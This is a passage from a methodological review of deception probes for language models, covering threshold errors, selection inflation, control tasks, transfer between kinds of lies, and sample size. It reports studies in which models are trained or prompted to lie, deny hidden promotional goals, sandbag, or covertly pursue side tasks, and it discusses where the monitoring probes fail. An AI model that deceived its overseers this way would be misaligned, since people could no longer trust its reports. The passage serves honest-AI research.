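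Another of their designs changes one line of the system prompt. They trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users, and to deny doing so. The same denial is a lie when the line reads "enterprise" and true when it reads "free". A probe could separate these two cases by responding only to the word "enterprise", so the team also asked the enterprise version about goals it did not have. The model lies only when it has the enterprise line and is asked about Bird Labs. At a threshold that flagged at most 2 percent of honest enterprise answers, the probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 2 percent of the free version's denials. The question alone had some effect, since the free version's denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than its answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75.

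### A threshold set on tokens

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their 2025 linear probe on pairs of prompts with the same text but different instructions, so the probe can learn only from the difference in instruction. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team cut the last five words of each factual statement, so the text usually stops before it becomes true or false, and trained the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens.

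The threshold is meant to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. The released code instead set it at the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores, so 1 percent of tokens scored above it.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported detection rate of at least 96 percent only by copying this discrepancy. When they set the threshold on each answer's average instead, the rate fell to 73.2 percent.

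It is surprising that correcting the threshold catches fewer lies, because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which should make a token-based threshold stricter. This can happen if the highest-scoring ordinary answers are short. Suppose 95 answers have 200 tokens each, with token scores spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and five answers have only five tokens each, with averages between 3.5 and 4.5. The short answers contain 25 of the 19,025 tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of token scores, which is about 2.4. All five average more than that, so the probe flags 5 percent of answers instead of 1 percent. A threshold that flags one answer in a hundred must be above 4, so the probe would miss a lie that averages 3, which the token-based threshold would have caught.

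Whatever the exact mechanism, the probe ranks answers as before, so the correction leaves its AUROC unchanged. The 96 percent may be an accurate detection rate, but at a higher false positive rate than stated. The corrected figure comes from the role-playing dataset alone, so it does not show how far detection would fall on others. It is consistent with Cooney and colleagues' result on their own test set, where the same method had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which means it caught at least 68 percent of the lies.

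Running the finished probe on a new set of ordinary answers and counting how many it flagged would have shown whether the rate was 1 percent. Collecting more lies would not have exposed the error, nor would using more ordinary answers to set the threshold, because the code would have pooled their tokens too.

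## How much can choosing the best layer or probe inflate the score?

Besides the threshold, researchers choose a layer, the tokens to read, the type of classifier, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and sometimes the wording of a follow-up question. If they compare many combinations on the test answers and report the best score, part of that score is due to luck. The suicide study's search for words had this fault, and a search over layers can have it too.

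*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a study of probes that detect insecure code, searches over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three strengths of regularisation. A search like this over all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would compare 960 probes (80 × 4 × 3).

### The best of 100 useless probes

Suppose the activations hold no information about lying, so every probe guesses at random. The table shows the average accuracy of the best probe when half the test answers are lies and the probes guess independently.

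| Probes tried | 34 test answers | 300 test answers | 1,000 test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 54% | 52% |
| 100 | 71% | 57% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 59% | 55% |

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the formula. Let F(k) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most k of n answers right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them has an expected accuracy of

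(1/n) × Σ k[F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ],

summed over k from 1 to n. Quadrupling the test set roughly halves the excess over 50 percent. Trying ten times as many probes adds only a few points.

Picking the best of many probes also makes significance tests misleading. A useless probe has about a 1 in 220 chance of getting 25 or more of 34 answers right, so a score that high looks like strong evidence of a signal. Among 100 such probes, the chance that at least one scores that high is 36 percent. Yauney and Mimno found the same problem in searches for good prompts. They ran 288 experiments, trying up to 200 prompts in each, and the best prompt beat the score expected from a single random guesser in 255. In 56 of those 255, it did no better than the score expected from the best of equally many random guessers.

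Choosing the threshold on the test answers inflates accuracy further. If researchers put the threshold wherever it works best, a single useless probe averages 59 percent accuracy on the 34 answers, and the best of 100 averages 76 percent. Picking the probe with the highest AUROC inflates the reported AUROC too.

Combining probes can inflate the score more than picking one. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), picking from k classifiers fixed in advance gives errors on the order of √(log k/n), while selectively combining them can give a bias as large as √(k/n). Suppose researchers take 100 useless probes, reverse each one that scores below 50 percent on the 34 test answers, and let them all vote. Each probe is then right on about 57 percent of those answers, and the majority is right on about 91 percent. On new answers, the vote is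 right only about half the time. The suicide study's stepwise search also built up a combination, which helps explain how its accuracy could be so far above the 68 percent expected from the best of 30 useless words.

### Why real probes inflate less

Real probes are rarely independent. Probes on neighbouring layers read similar activations and tend to misclassify the same answers, so trying both inflates the best score less than trying two independent probes would. If the scores of every pair of probes have correlation r, the best probe's expected lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.75, the best of 100 useless probes averages 61 percent on 34 answers, compared with 71 percent if the probes were independent. With r at 0.9, it averages 57 percent.

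Mania and colleagues compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. This similarity may partly explain why researchers who built a new ImageNet test set found little or no score inflation after almost a decade of reuse of the original. But the original test set has 50,000 images, and AI Liar, a dataset for testing deception probes, has 54 answers.

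Even when the probes are similar, all their scores will be too high if the test answers happen to be easy, which is a risk with any small sample. When one layer is far better than the rest, choosing the best score adds almost no inflation.

### How recent papers choose their probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report two kinds of selection separately. They train probes on instruction pairs and vary the wording of the instructions. To pick the best single probe, they hold out 50 answers from each of three of their ten datasets and never test on those answers. The chosen probe has an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for a standard wording. Because they used only 150 answers to choose it, they may have missed a better probe, but this does not inflate the chosen probe's score. However, one of the three datasets is AI Liar, and if its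 54 answers include the 50 held out, only four remain for testing.

Their second figure, 0.797, comes from using the test answers to pick the best specialised probe for each dataset. Each of these 16 probes targets one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Natarajan and colleagues call this a "post-hoc oracle analysis" and present the result as a ceiling on what matching probes to types of deception could achieve. On all ten datasets, at least one specialised probe beat the standard one. That alone is weak evidence that specialised probes are better, because it would happen about 55 percent of the time if all 17 probes were equally good. But some of the gains are too large to be explained by luck. On one set of lies told under pressure, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, while picking the best of 16 equally good, independent probes would add only about 0.06.

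The team also picked the best specialised probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45 percent of the time, versus about 6 percent by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but the true ceiling is probably lower than 0.797. The chosen probes' average AUROC on the second halves would be a fairer estimate of it. The team also tested probes on synthetic data without selection, using the probe that matched each type of deception. The matched probe beat the standard probe on 12 of 16 types. This supports matching probes to deception types, but does not show that the gain would reach the ceiling.

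Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of model access, training data and probe size 64 times, using eight splits of the data and eight random seeds for training the probe. Their contour plots show the best of the 64 test scores, while their line plots and tables show the mean. They chose settings such as the learning rate by cross-validation within the training data. The table lists the best and mean scores for probes that use only the text of the question and reply.

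| Model | Mean AUROC, 560 transcripts | Best of 64 | Mean AUROC, 3,000 transcripts | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| Gemma | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.815 | 0.843 | 0.866 | 0.881 |
| Qwen | 0.776 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.868 |

The mean is a better forecast of what an auditor would achieve than the maximum, which is meant to show what an auditor could achieve with given resources. An auditor could not know in advance which run would do best on new answers, and the best run may simply have had the easiest test statements. The choice between mean and maximum matters less for comparisons, because selection inflates both of the scores being compared. With 3,000 transcripts, access to Mistral's hidden layers adds 0.206 to the mean and 0.187 to the maximum.

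Yoo and Skapars call their best result an upper bound for another reason. They choose the probe's inputs using labelled answers from the target dataset, the one to which the probe is supposed to transfer. They first reduce the training activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. Starting from none, they repeatedly add the component that most improves AUROC on the target dataset. A search that ends with 15 components compares almost 1,500 probes. They choose components on four fifths of the target answers and test on the remaining fifth, so the test answers don't influence the choice. The score is still optimistic for an unfamiliar kind of lie, because the search needs labelled examples of that lie. They therefore also tried having a language model choose the components from descriptions of what each captures, without any target data.

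They used the layer that had transferred best between datasets in an earlier study. If that study used the same datasets, this choice may slightly inflate their baseline's score, even though they did not search over layers themselves.

Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes on separate questions and instructions, but they compared three wordings of the follow-up question on the main test set. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 with "Did you lie?" and 0.79 with each of the other two, so they used "Did you lie?" for their main results. Choosing among three similar wordings across about 30 models can inflate the median only slightly, and they published the results for all three.

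Other teams also avoid using test data for selection. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set alone. The study of insecure code reports the cross-validated score used for each choice alongside the score on 152 held-out samples, so readers can see any drop. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose training settings on one model and checked them on two others. In seven of eight comparisons, these settings ranked first or second among the 16 or 32 combinations tried. In the eighth, they ranked sixth, with an AUROC 0.028 below the best combination's.

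### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe had found information in the activations or had merely learned the task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the arbitrary ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its success on the real labels was much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations contained part-of-speech information.

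Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 vs. 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4 points).

Researchers could test a lie probe by giving each statement an arbitrary label and applying it to all transcripts about that statement. If the training and test data are properly split by statement, a probe trained on these labels should score about 50 percent, so a clearly higher score would reveal leakage.

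Researchers can also measure the inflation from selection by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the whole search, including the choice of layer, after each shuffle. The best score from each search shows what selection can produce when there is no signal, and these scores already account for similarity between probes. Retraining only the winning probe on shuffled labels would not measure this inflation.

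Researchers can shuffle labels while preserving a suspected confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Since a probe might only detect the position, the researchers shuffled labels among cases at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other. A researcher studying lies could shuffle labels within each topic to test whether a probe only detects the topic.

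*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural tasks that reward memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a random model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

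A good result on a control task also cannot show that a probe detects lying. A probe that detects only the instruction to lie can do well on the real labels and badly on arbitrary ones, just as a probe that detects lying would.

### Keeping the test out of the choice

The mildest remedy is nested cross-validation, which suits small datasets but corrects only for the choices that researchers repeat in every round. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, compares nested with ordinary cross-validation on two models. The ordinary scores were 0.005 higher on one and 0.026 lower on the other, and the paper concludes that selection did not inflate its results. But the nested search it describes chose only the number of dimensions, from ten options, not the layer.

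A locked test set gives stronger protection against an inflated score if researchers use it only once, because its results can't influence even their informal decisions. The protection weakens if they revise the probe after seeing the score and test it again. A public test set also becomes less useful as other teams use it to choose their methods.

Preregistration adds a public commitment to the layer, settings, exclusions and main measure before anyone sees the test results. For example, it stops researchers from switching to AUROC because the balanced accuracy was disappointing. It works only if it covers every choice, including choices like which words to use in the suicide study.

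The strongest remedy is a test built by another team, because the developers cannot tune a probe to it even by accident. Cooney and colleagues, who built both the detectors and the tests in their own study, describe games in which a red team prepares transcripts containing lies and a blue team tries to find them without too many false alarms. A low score could mean that selection had inflated the original result, or that the new lies were of a different kind. Testing the probe on fresh answers produced by the original method would help distinguish these explanations.

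## Does a probe that detects one kind of lie detect others?

A probe can do badly on another team's test even if nobody inflated its original score, because the test may contain a kind of lie that was not in the probe's training data. Collecting more examples may not help if they are all of the same kind as the old ones.

### Four models and one kind of lie

Goyal and colleagues trained probes only on instructed lies, in which the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a simple fact. They did this separately for Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B, at seven training sizes from 100 to 3,000 transcripts. They then scored the finished probes, without refitting them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

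- **Denied knowledge.** A user who states a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model denies knowing it.
- **Wrong choice.** A similar user asks for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the model gives a different letter from the one it gives in a neutral setting.
- **Convincing game.** The user asks whether the model would describe itself as, say, selfish or supportive, and the model claims the opposite of its usual self-description. The system prompt either tells it to lie or asks it to convince the user that it has a certain property.

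With 3,000 transcripts and activations from six layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the other kinds. The scores behind the second average vary widely. The table is blank where Liars' Bench has no usable transcripts for a model.

| Test set | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Denied knowledge, all replies | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
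| Denied knowledge, denials only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| Convincing game | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The best figure, 0.87 for Qwen, has the same weakness as Al Zami and colleagues' result on Llama. Denials made up 540 of Qwen's 571 lies but only 47 of its 2,000 honest replies. Among denials alone, the AUROC was 0.62. That estimate is imprecise because so few denials were honest, but even the upper end of its 95 percent interval is about 0.70.

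Adding training data improved detection of instructed lies at every step. On the new kinds, the average held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined:

| Training transcripts | 100 | 180 | 300 | 560 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies (largest probes) | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| New kinds (all probe sizes) | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.668 |

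The decline is small and uneven. As the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, AUROC fell on seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and rose on the other four. The largest fall was 0.157, for Mistral's wrong choices, and the largest rise was 0.072, for Gemma's convincing game. Goyal and colleagues also made 330 comparisons by layer and probe size. AUROC clearly fell in 82 of them, clearly rose in 50 and did not clearly change in 198. This is good evidence that adding instructed lies doesn't help a probe detect other kinds, and weaker evidence that it makes detection worse. The results don't show what more varied instructed lies would do, since the largest training sets mostly added repeat transcripts about the same statements.

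### Intent to lie or traces of an instruction?

Goyal and colleagues suspect that their probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. If so, using more data or more layers would fit the probes more closely to a signal that is absent when a model lies without being told to.

Some of their results fit this account. On Llama, probe performance fell by 0.18 from instructed lies to the convincing game, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, and by 0.49 from instructed lies to wrong choices, where it does not. Goyal and colleagues also trained some probes on only the text and eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, without activations. As the training set grew, these probes got slightly better at detecting new kinds of lies, by 0.033 on average, while probes with activations got slightly worse.

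But the convincing game also resembles instructed lies in that both produce replies in full sentences, whereas a wrong choice is a single letter. If more data had taught a probe to recognise the instruction better, transfer to the convincing game should have improved on both models tested, but it improved on Gemma and not on Llama.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret similar probes more favourably. They trained 2,000 probes on instruction pairs, varying the wording of the pair, the factual statements, the tokens read and the layer. The wording explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. On Gemma 2 9B, the layer explained 2.7 percent, the statements 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the lie is about.

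Their experiment cannot show whether a probe detects intent or a trace of the instruction. Only the instruction differs within each pair, so either kind of probe would depend heavily on the wording and hardly at all on the facts. The percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. All the training sets consisted of factual statements, so the 2.5 percent does not show that training on other kinds of material would make little difference.

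Lies that a model tells without being explicitly instructed to lie are a better test. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game but 0.374 on a set in which models are under pressure to misstate facts they know. In one example, a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

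An AUROC well below 0.5 means a probe responds to a real difference but ranks the two groups in the wrong order. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports an extreme case with logistic regression probes on Mistral. The probes in the last column were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other. They used activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Layer a fifth of the way through | Layer two thirds of the way through | Probe trained on this kind |
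|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In 87 percent of pairs from the denied-knowledge set, the probe on the later layer wrongly ranked the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing its scores would fix this but ruin its result on the convincing game. Researchers also can't assume that a layer chosen using one kind of lie will suit another, because the later layer was better for the convincing game but much worse for wrong choices.

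Goyal and colleagues' probes for Mistral scored 0.68 on lies in which the model denies knowing something, compared with 0.13 in Liars' Bench. Sampling error cannot explain this difference, because Liars' Bench has 697 such lies from Mistral. The two studies used different training data, layers and probe inputs, and any of these could explain it.

### The right information, the wrong direction

A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars's role-playing probe, for instance, did worst on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), with an AUROC of 0.61, but a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.87.

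Choosing different components as the probe's inputs closed part of this gap. When labelled examples from the target dataset guided the choice, a probe trained only on role-playing scored 0.83 on sandbagging, up from 0.61, and 0.93 on one of two insider-trading datasets, up from 0.71. When a language model chose the components from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.66 and 0.88. Most of the improvement on insider trading was therefore possible without examples of the new lies, but most of the improvement on sandbagging required them. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set of activations. These results come from one small model and one training dataset.

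*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of material, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Its statements were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise.

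They also had the model pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled its true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. Probes failed here too, but this is less worrying because a true statement made in that role is hardly a lie.

A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. One set of weights can therefore cover very different material, but this result doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind of lie absent from training, because the training data included every kind in the test. Since the probe computes a weighted sum, it could have succeeded by adding together a separate cue for each kind.

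Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the weights of two probes, one trained on the old kind (w_A) and one on the new kind (w_B). Their measure of similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B is nearly perfect on that data, a probe whose scores correlate with those of w_B is bound to do well, so the result is less surprising than it looks. Computing the measure also requires labelled lies of the new kind, which someone worried about unfamiliar lies does not have.

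The similarity between kinds of lie can change during a model's training. Probes trained on factual and similar statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which its developers had trained further to act as an assistant.

Testing a probe on lies about different topics is a poor substitute for testing it on different kinds of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography and tested them on lies about science and history. Every test across topics gave an AUROC of 1.0. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves testing on a different format of lie to later work.

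### 163,016 transcripts in 28 families

Unlike Goyal and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on as many kinds of material as they could find. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 28 families of transcripts. For 19 of them, which make up 76 percent of the transcripts, they added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to material from existing datasets. Five more contain lies and honest answers from deception games, from instructions or pressure to lie, and from disreputable personas. The last four cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting the result of an earlier action.

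They trained four types of probe on between 3,000 and about 153,000 of these transcripts, drawing equally from all 28 families except when using the full set. They then tested the probes on AI agents that sometimes secretly pursued a second task, which was unlike most of the training data. On each of the three largest models, detection was still improving at the largest training size.

The last increase in training data, from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, raised AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and model, and nine of the gains had intervals that excluded zero. Ten of the gains were 0.010 or less, but gains that small can still matter near the top of the scale, since going from 0.977 to 0.987 removes over 40 percent of the wrongly ordered pairs. The largest gain, 0.175, is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests, because the team trained that probe on just one random sample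 of 39,000 transcripts.

Goyal and colleagues found that more data stopped helping with unfamiliar lies at about 560 transcripts, while Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it was still helping at 153,000. We can't conclude from this comparison that variety makes the difference, because the studies used different models, probes and tests. They also barely overlap in size, since Goyal and colleagues stopped at 3,000 transcripts, where Hollinsworth and colleagues began. And Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of families at 28 while they added transcripts, so new families cannot explain the improvement.

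### Does variety matter more than count?

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this directly on one model, Qwen3.5-397B. They fixed the number of training transcripts and varied the number of source families from one to 28. They repeated this with ten random orderings of the families, training 640 probes in all.

Training on more families helped little. Of 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families, 16 showed a clear gain and one showed a clear loss. Fifteen of the gains occurred with 6,000 transcripts, and nine of those were improvements of 0.016 to 0.049 in AUROC over training on a single family. With 15,000 transcripts, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005. With 3,000 transcripts, the results varied too much between orderings to support a conclusion.

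This counts against variety as the main explanation, at least when variety means the number of families. However, no family contains more than about 7,500 usable training transcripts, so the team could not test the effect of training on a very large number of examples from one family. The families also differ more in source material than in kind of lie. Nineteen of the 28 use the follow-up format, as did the test, in which the researchers asked after each of the agent's actions whether it had done anything the user had not requested. A randomly chosen family therefore had about a two in three chance of matching the test's format.

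Other studies disagree about whether more varied training data helps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset of questions failed on others, so it trained probes on many datasets. Using more than about 800 examples from each brought no significant gain. But when Cooney and colleagues retrained Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies did not improve. Across 31 models it was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. Balanced accuracy rose on some models but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

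The contrast between honest and deceptive examples within each family may matter more than count or variety. In FIBS, the first answer can be honest or deceptive, and the reply to the follow-up question can be true or false in either case. A model that lies and then admits it gives an honest final reply. Signs of an earlier lie, or of pressure to tell one, therefore appear in both honest and deceptive examples, and a probe can't use them to tell the two apart. In Goyal and colleagues' training data, however, every lie followed an instruction to deceive, and most honest answers did not. So one well-constructed family could be more useful than several with this flaw. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes an earlier probe with a similar safeguard, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same system prompt and user message.

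To separate the effect of the number of transcripts from that of the variety of lies, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment and test only on kinds of lie left out of training. With 12 kinds, for example, they could set aside four for testing and train on one, two, four or eight of the others, using 500, 2,000 or 8,000 transcripts in total each time, and then repeat the experiment with other kinds set aside. AUROC on the withheld kinds should rise with the number of transcripts for a fixed number of kinds if count matters, and with the number of kinds for a fixed total if variety matters. Each kind would need 8,000 transcripts about different questions, or repetition would again limit the largest training sets. To test the effect of the contrast, researchers could run everything twice, once with the instruction to lie present only for lies and once with it present for honest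 answers too.

### Three kinds of lie are a sample of three

A claim about lies in general treats the kinds in a test as a sample of all the kinds a model might tell. Each kind then counts as one observation, however many transcripts it has. Llama is the only model on which Goyal and colleagues could test all three new kinds. Using all the denied-knowledge replies, its AUROCs of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.81 average 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The 95 percent interval for the average over all kinds is

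0.62 ± 4.30 × 0.165/√3,

which runs from 0.21 to 1.03. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three values give only a rough idea of how much kinds differ. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the formula is breaking down, but the sample plainly cannot tell a nearly perfect general detector from a useless one. The four results for the later layer in *Beyond Liars' Bench* are no more informative. They average 0.46, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.95.

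The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets, and its standard deviation was also 0.165. If that is typical, the margin of error shrinks as follows:

| Kinds of lie tested | 3 | 4 | 10 | 28 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the average AUROC | ±0.41 | ±0.26 | ±0.12 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |

More transcripts of the same kinds of lie would barely improve the estimate of a probe's average AUROC across kinds. If the true AUROCs for different kinds have a standard deviation of 0.165, and researchers measure each one with a standard error of 0.03, the average over three kinds has a standard error of 0.097. With unlimited transcripts of each kind, it would still be 0.095.

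Even a precise average gives little assurance that a probe will detect the next unfamiliar kind of lie. Researchers could instead set a pass mark, such as an AUROC of 0.9, and estimate the share of kinds on which the probe reaches it, using the same calculation as for a test with no errors. If a probe passes on all three kinds tested, the share of all kinds on which it would pass could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With four passes out of four, the lower limit is 47 percent. Showing that a probe passes on at least 90 percent of kinds would require testing 29 kinds without a failure.

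These figures assume that researchers draw independent kinds of lie at random from a complete list, but no such list exists. Researchers test the kinds that someone has managed to elicit and label, which may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. Some kinds are also near duplicates. Natarajan and colleagues had 16 specialised probes, which fell into four groups. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Half of the ten test datasets came from a single benchmark, so they probably count as fewer than ten independent kinds.

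Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which type of deception concerns them and use a probe trained to detect it. Any claim about honesty then covers only one kind of lie, and a few hundred independent prompts may be enough to test it. This suits a company worried about a sales assistant hiding a product's faults, for example. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is deceiving people in a way nobody has thought to test.

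## How many models does a general claim need?

In a study of language models in general, each model is a single observation no matter how many prompts it answers, like a participant in a brain-imaging study. Prompts are the sample when the claim is about one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists who experiment on language models, warns against counting many outputs of one model as independent participants.

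### Two sources of error

Suppose researchers test a detector on M models with P prompts each and average the results. The variance of that average is

V = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(MP),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the detector's true accuracy between models, and σ_w is the standard deviation of single results within a model. The formula follows from one that Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, use to plan experiments on people. More prompts shrink only the second term.

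Suppose σ_b is 0.10 and σ_w is 0.40, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result that is right 80 percent of the time. With four models and 1,000 prompts each, the first term is 0.01/4 = 0.0025 and the second is 0.16/4,000 = 0.00004. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.050.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.100 | unknown |
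| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.050 | ±0.16 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.050 | ±0.16 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 0.026 | ±0.05 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.017 | ±0.03 |

Testing four models on ten times as many prompts barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original 4,000 prompts over 16 models halves it. The 95% margin of error shrinks even more, because the number by which the standard error is multiplied also falls, from 3.18 with four models to 2.13 with 16. This multiplier depends on the number of models because researchers have to estimate the spread between models from the ones they tested. They can't calculate a margin from a single model, since it gives no information about that spread.

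In this example the two sources of error are equal at 16 prompts per model (0.16/0.01), and by a few hundred prompts the error from sampling prompts is negligible. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in people when they reanalysed a gambling task in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. The standard deviation was 0.47 within people and 0.15 between them. Going from five choices per person to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but choices beyond 40 hardly helped.

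Adding a model takes more work than adding a prompt, since each model needs its own training answers and its own probe. If adding a model takes as much work as adding c test prompts, the most efficient design uses (σ_w/σ_b)√c prompts per model, where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations within and between models. If c is 10,000 and σ_w is four times σ_b, that is 400 prompts per model.

The formula also assumes that every model gets different prompts. Researchers usually give all models the same ones, so if the detector misclassifies a prompt on every model, adding models won't average out that error. If such prompts accounted for 0.03 of the 0.16 within-model variance, the standard error for 16 models with 250 shared prompts would rise from 0.026 to 0.028. Sharing prompts still helps when comparing two conditions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in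 psychology* (2025) recommends comparing them item by item, which bases the inference on the sample of items instead of the few models tested. The conclusion then applies only to those models.

How much models differ depends on what researchers measure. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of memory in six models, found that differences between models explained 4 percent of the variance in one outcome and 36 and 49 percent in two others. The study limits its conclusions about the latter two to the six models. The same number of models can therefore be ample for one measure and far too small for another, even in the same experiment.

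### Thirty-one models

For lie detectors, the best estimate of the spread comes from the prompted-lying test of Cooney and colleagues, which covered 31 models from nine developers, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The team compared four detectors: the "Did you lie?" probe, the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions, and a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the subject model's reasoning and answer.

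| Detector | Lowest balanced accuracy | Highest | On Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated questions (28 models) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Judge | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

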